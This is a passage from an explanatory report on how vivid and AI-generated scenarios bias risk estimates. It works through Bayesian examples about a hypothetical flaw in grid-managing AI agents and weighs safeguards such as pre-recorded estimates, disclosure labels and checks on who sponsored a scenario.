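The gap may have an innocent explanation. The team may have learned something else from the video, such as a route to failure it had never considered, or it may have set the ratio too low. The justified figure would be 7.3% with a ratio of 1.5 and 13.6% with a ratio of 3, so a modest disagreement about the ratio can explain the whole gap. The best judge of the ratio is a colleague who has read a one-sentence description of the incident but hasn't seen the video. If the team finds no other new information and the colleague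 also says two, the 2.5 points are inflation.

The hospital scenes don't affect the probability of the flaw, but they may rightly change the team's view of how much harm a blackout would do. The team should record that judgment separately from its probability estimate.

The same check works for reassuring scenarios. Suppose the team starts again at 5% but watches a film from the company that sells the agents, in which the grid keeps running through a storm and engineers relax in a bright control room. The team lowers its estimate to 1%. The only new fact in the film is that the agents passed an outside audit. The team thinks the agents would have a 40% chance of passing if the flaw exists and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so the odds should fall from 1/19 to 1/38, a probability of about 2.6%. The remaining 1.6 points are deflation, unless the team learned something else.

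The reassuring film caused a smaller unjustified change than the frightening video, 1.6 percentage points compared with 2.5, but a larger proportional error. It left the team's estimate more than 60% too low, while the frightening video left it about a quarter too high. Teams that look only at percentage points will tend to overlook underestimates of small risks.

If the team watches both films, and the two facts are independent given the state of the flaw, the ratios of 2 and ½ cancel. The estimate should return to 5%, whichever film came first.

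### How strong the evidence for each safeguard is

Recording estimates before anyone sees the scenario makes the check above possible. This is worth doing because people misremember their earlier answers, as Thomas and colleagues found with students' answers about soft drinks. A record reveals a change but may not prevent it. The experiments don't show whether writing down an estimate of 5% makes people less swayed by a film, or whether it makes them cling to 5% when the film contains good evidence.

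The evidence for showing people several contrasting futures is mixed, and Abdelwahed and colleagues also find mixed evidence that scenario planning reduces bias. Seeing several futures moved transport experts towards more flexible plans, but it worsened business students' sales forecasts and led Tetlock's experts to assign inflated probabilities. Strategists and policymakers can therefore use several futures to test a plan, provided they don't derive probabilities from them.

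There is weaker evidence for writing your own scenario before seeing the generated one, because no experiment has directly compared writing scenarios with receiving them. It is still worth trying, since it takes perhaps 20 minutes and preserves ideas that a polished text might crowd out.

A statement such as "this path has about a 2% chance, and all paths to this outcome together have about 20%" directly addresses the confusion between one path and the whole category. None of the labeling experiments tested such a statement. The nearest evidence is that students made fewer conjunction errors when a question drew their attention to numbers of people. A confident 2% for an AI catastrophe could also suggest false precision and mislead as much as the film. Giving a range and naming the person who estimated it is more honest.

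Separating a scenario's new facts from its atmosphere makes sense in principle because only information about the world can justify changing a probability estimate. It is unknown whether teams can do this reliably. Hou and colleagues' comparison of differently worded explanations suggests that facts matter more than style in sober texts, but it provides little evidence about films. The simplest method is for one person to list the new facts in plain sentences and give only that list to whoever makes the estimate.

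Disclosing that AI made a scenario is the best-tested safeguard, but tests show that labels can weaken belief in true claims as well as false ones, so they don't reliably bring belief closer to the evidence. The stronger reasons for disclosure are honesty and correcting the impression that a film took great effort to make.

Official practice on disclosure varies. Government Communications, which sets policy for the British government's campaigns, promises to tell people when they are dealing with an AI-powered service instead of a person. It commits to declaring some other uses of generative AI "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign". Read literally, that lets a department omit a label when it would weaken the message, which is when viewers would most want to know.

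Evidence on naming a scenario's sponsor is scarcer. Sarma and colleagues state in their RAND report that language models did most of the drafting under human direction and review, and that income from operations and philanthropic gifts paid for the work. Knowing who paid helps readers consider what the sponsor would like them to believe, which an AI label alone doesn't do.

### Scenarios made to persuade

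A sponsor can mislead by selecting among true incidents. Suppose the frightening video about the power grid came from a firm that sells backup systems. The firm searched the records of ten foreign operators and would have used an incident at any of them. If each operator has a 40% chance of an incident when the flaw exists and a 20% chance when it doesn't, and the operators are otherwise independent, the firm has a 99% chance of finding at least one incident if the flaw exists and an 89% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1, and the justified estimate from 9.5% to about 5.5%.

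The incident at the substations is real and may be described accurately, but it is weak evidence because the firm was almost certain to find something. A team that receives such a film should ask how many places the makers searched and what they left out. A seller of grid software could use the same technique by commissioning several audits and filming only the one that went well.

Whoever chooses the scenarios can also steer a decision, since the transport experts' advice moved towards whatever suited the scenario they had received. A sponsor could exploit this effect by supplying only one scenario, or one strong scenario and two feeble ones. Generative AI makes it easier to do this to each official individually, with scenarios that include the official's own town and family. Ashkinaze and colleagues' warning about invented risks applies here.

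Documented cases of a sponsor manipulating officials with a generated scenario are hard to find, so the size of the danger is uncertain. But sponsors can have clear motives. Companies want lighter rules or larger contracts, campaigners want attention, and investors who have bet on falling share prices can gain from a frightening story about the economy.

Strategists and policymakers can test a generated scenario by giving a language model the same facts and asking for the opposite scenario. If the second is just as convincing, the first was convincing because of its writing, and the facts favour neither side. The test can fail when the facts do favour one side but the writing hides this, so an expert still has to compare the two scenarios.

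A persuasive scenario can also change the outcome it describes. Pérez-Ortiz warns that forecasts may become self-fulfilling by influencing officials, markets and public opinion. A government that sees only scenarios of an AI arms race may start racing, which would seem to confirm them. A successful warning prevents the accident it described and may then look exaggerated. In both cases, officials can't judge the original estimate simply by waiting to see what happens.

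### The cost of excluding vivid material

A ministry worried about manipulation could ban generated stories and films from its risk assessments. That would remove one source of exaggerated risk estimates, but the existing material would still be biased toward familiar risks, which have past cases, statistics and departments responsible for them. An unfamiliar risk may be described only in a story, so a team that accepts only documented risks would repeat the mistake of the flood-plain residents who worried only about floods like the recent ones.

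Formal methods don't solve this problem. Polyscene's model of shipping left out rail transport, so none of its Panama Canal scenarios could show the shipping company Maersk moving containers across Panama by train, as it did in the 2024 drought. A language model trained on accounts of past droughts might have suggested this within seconds, along with several ideas that make no sense. Experts need some time to sort such ideas, but they can't assess one that nobody has proposed.

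The two dangers also arise at different stages of the work, so a team can guard against both. It can use vivid material freely while it looks for risks and dependencies, and write down each one it finds in a plain sentence. Colleagues who haven't seen the material then judge how likely each one is. The risk of a flaw in the grid's AI agents would enter the assessment at 5%, rise to 9.5% if the incident abroad turned out to be good evidence, and stay on the list even if everyone thought the film was absurd.
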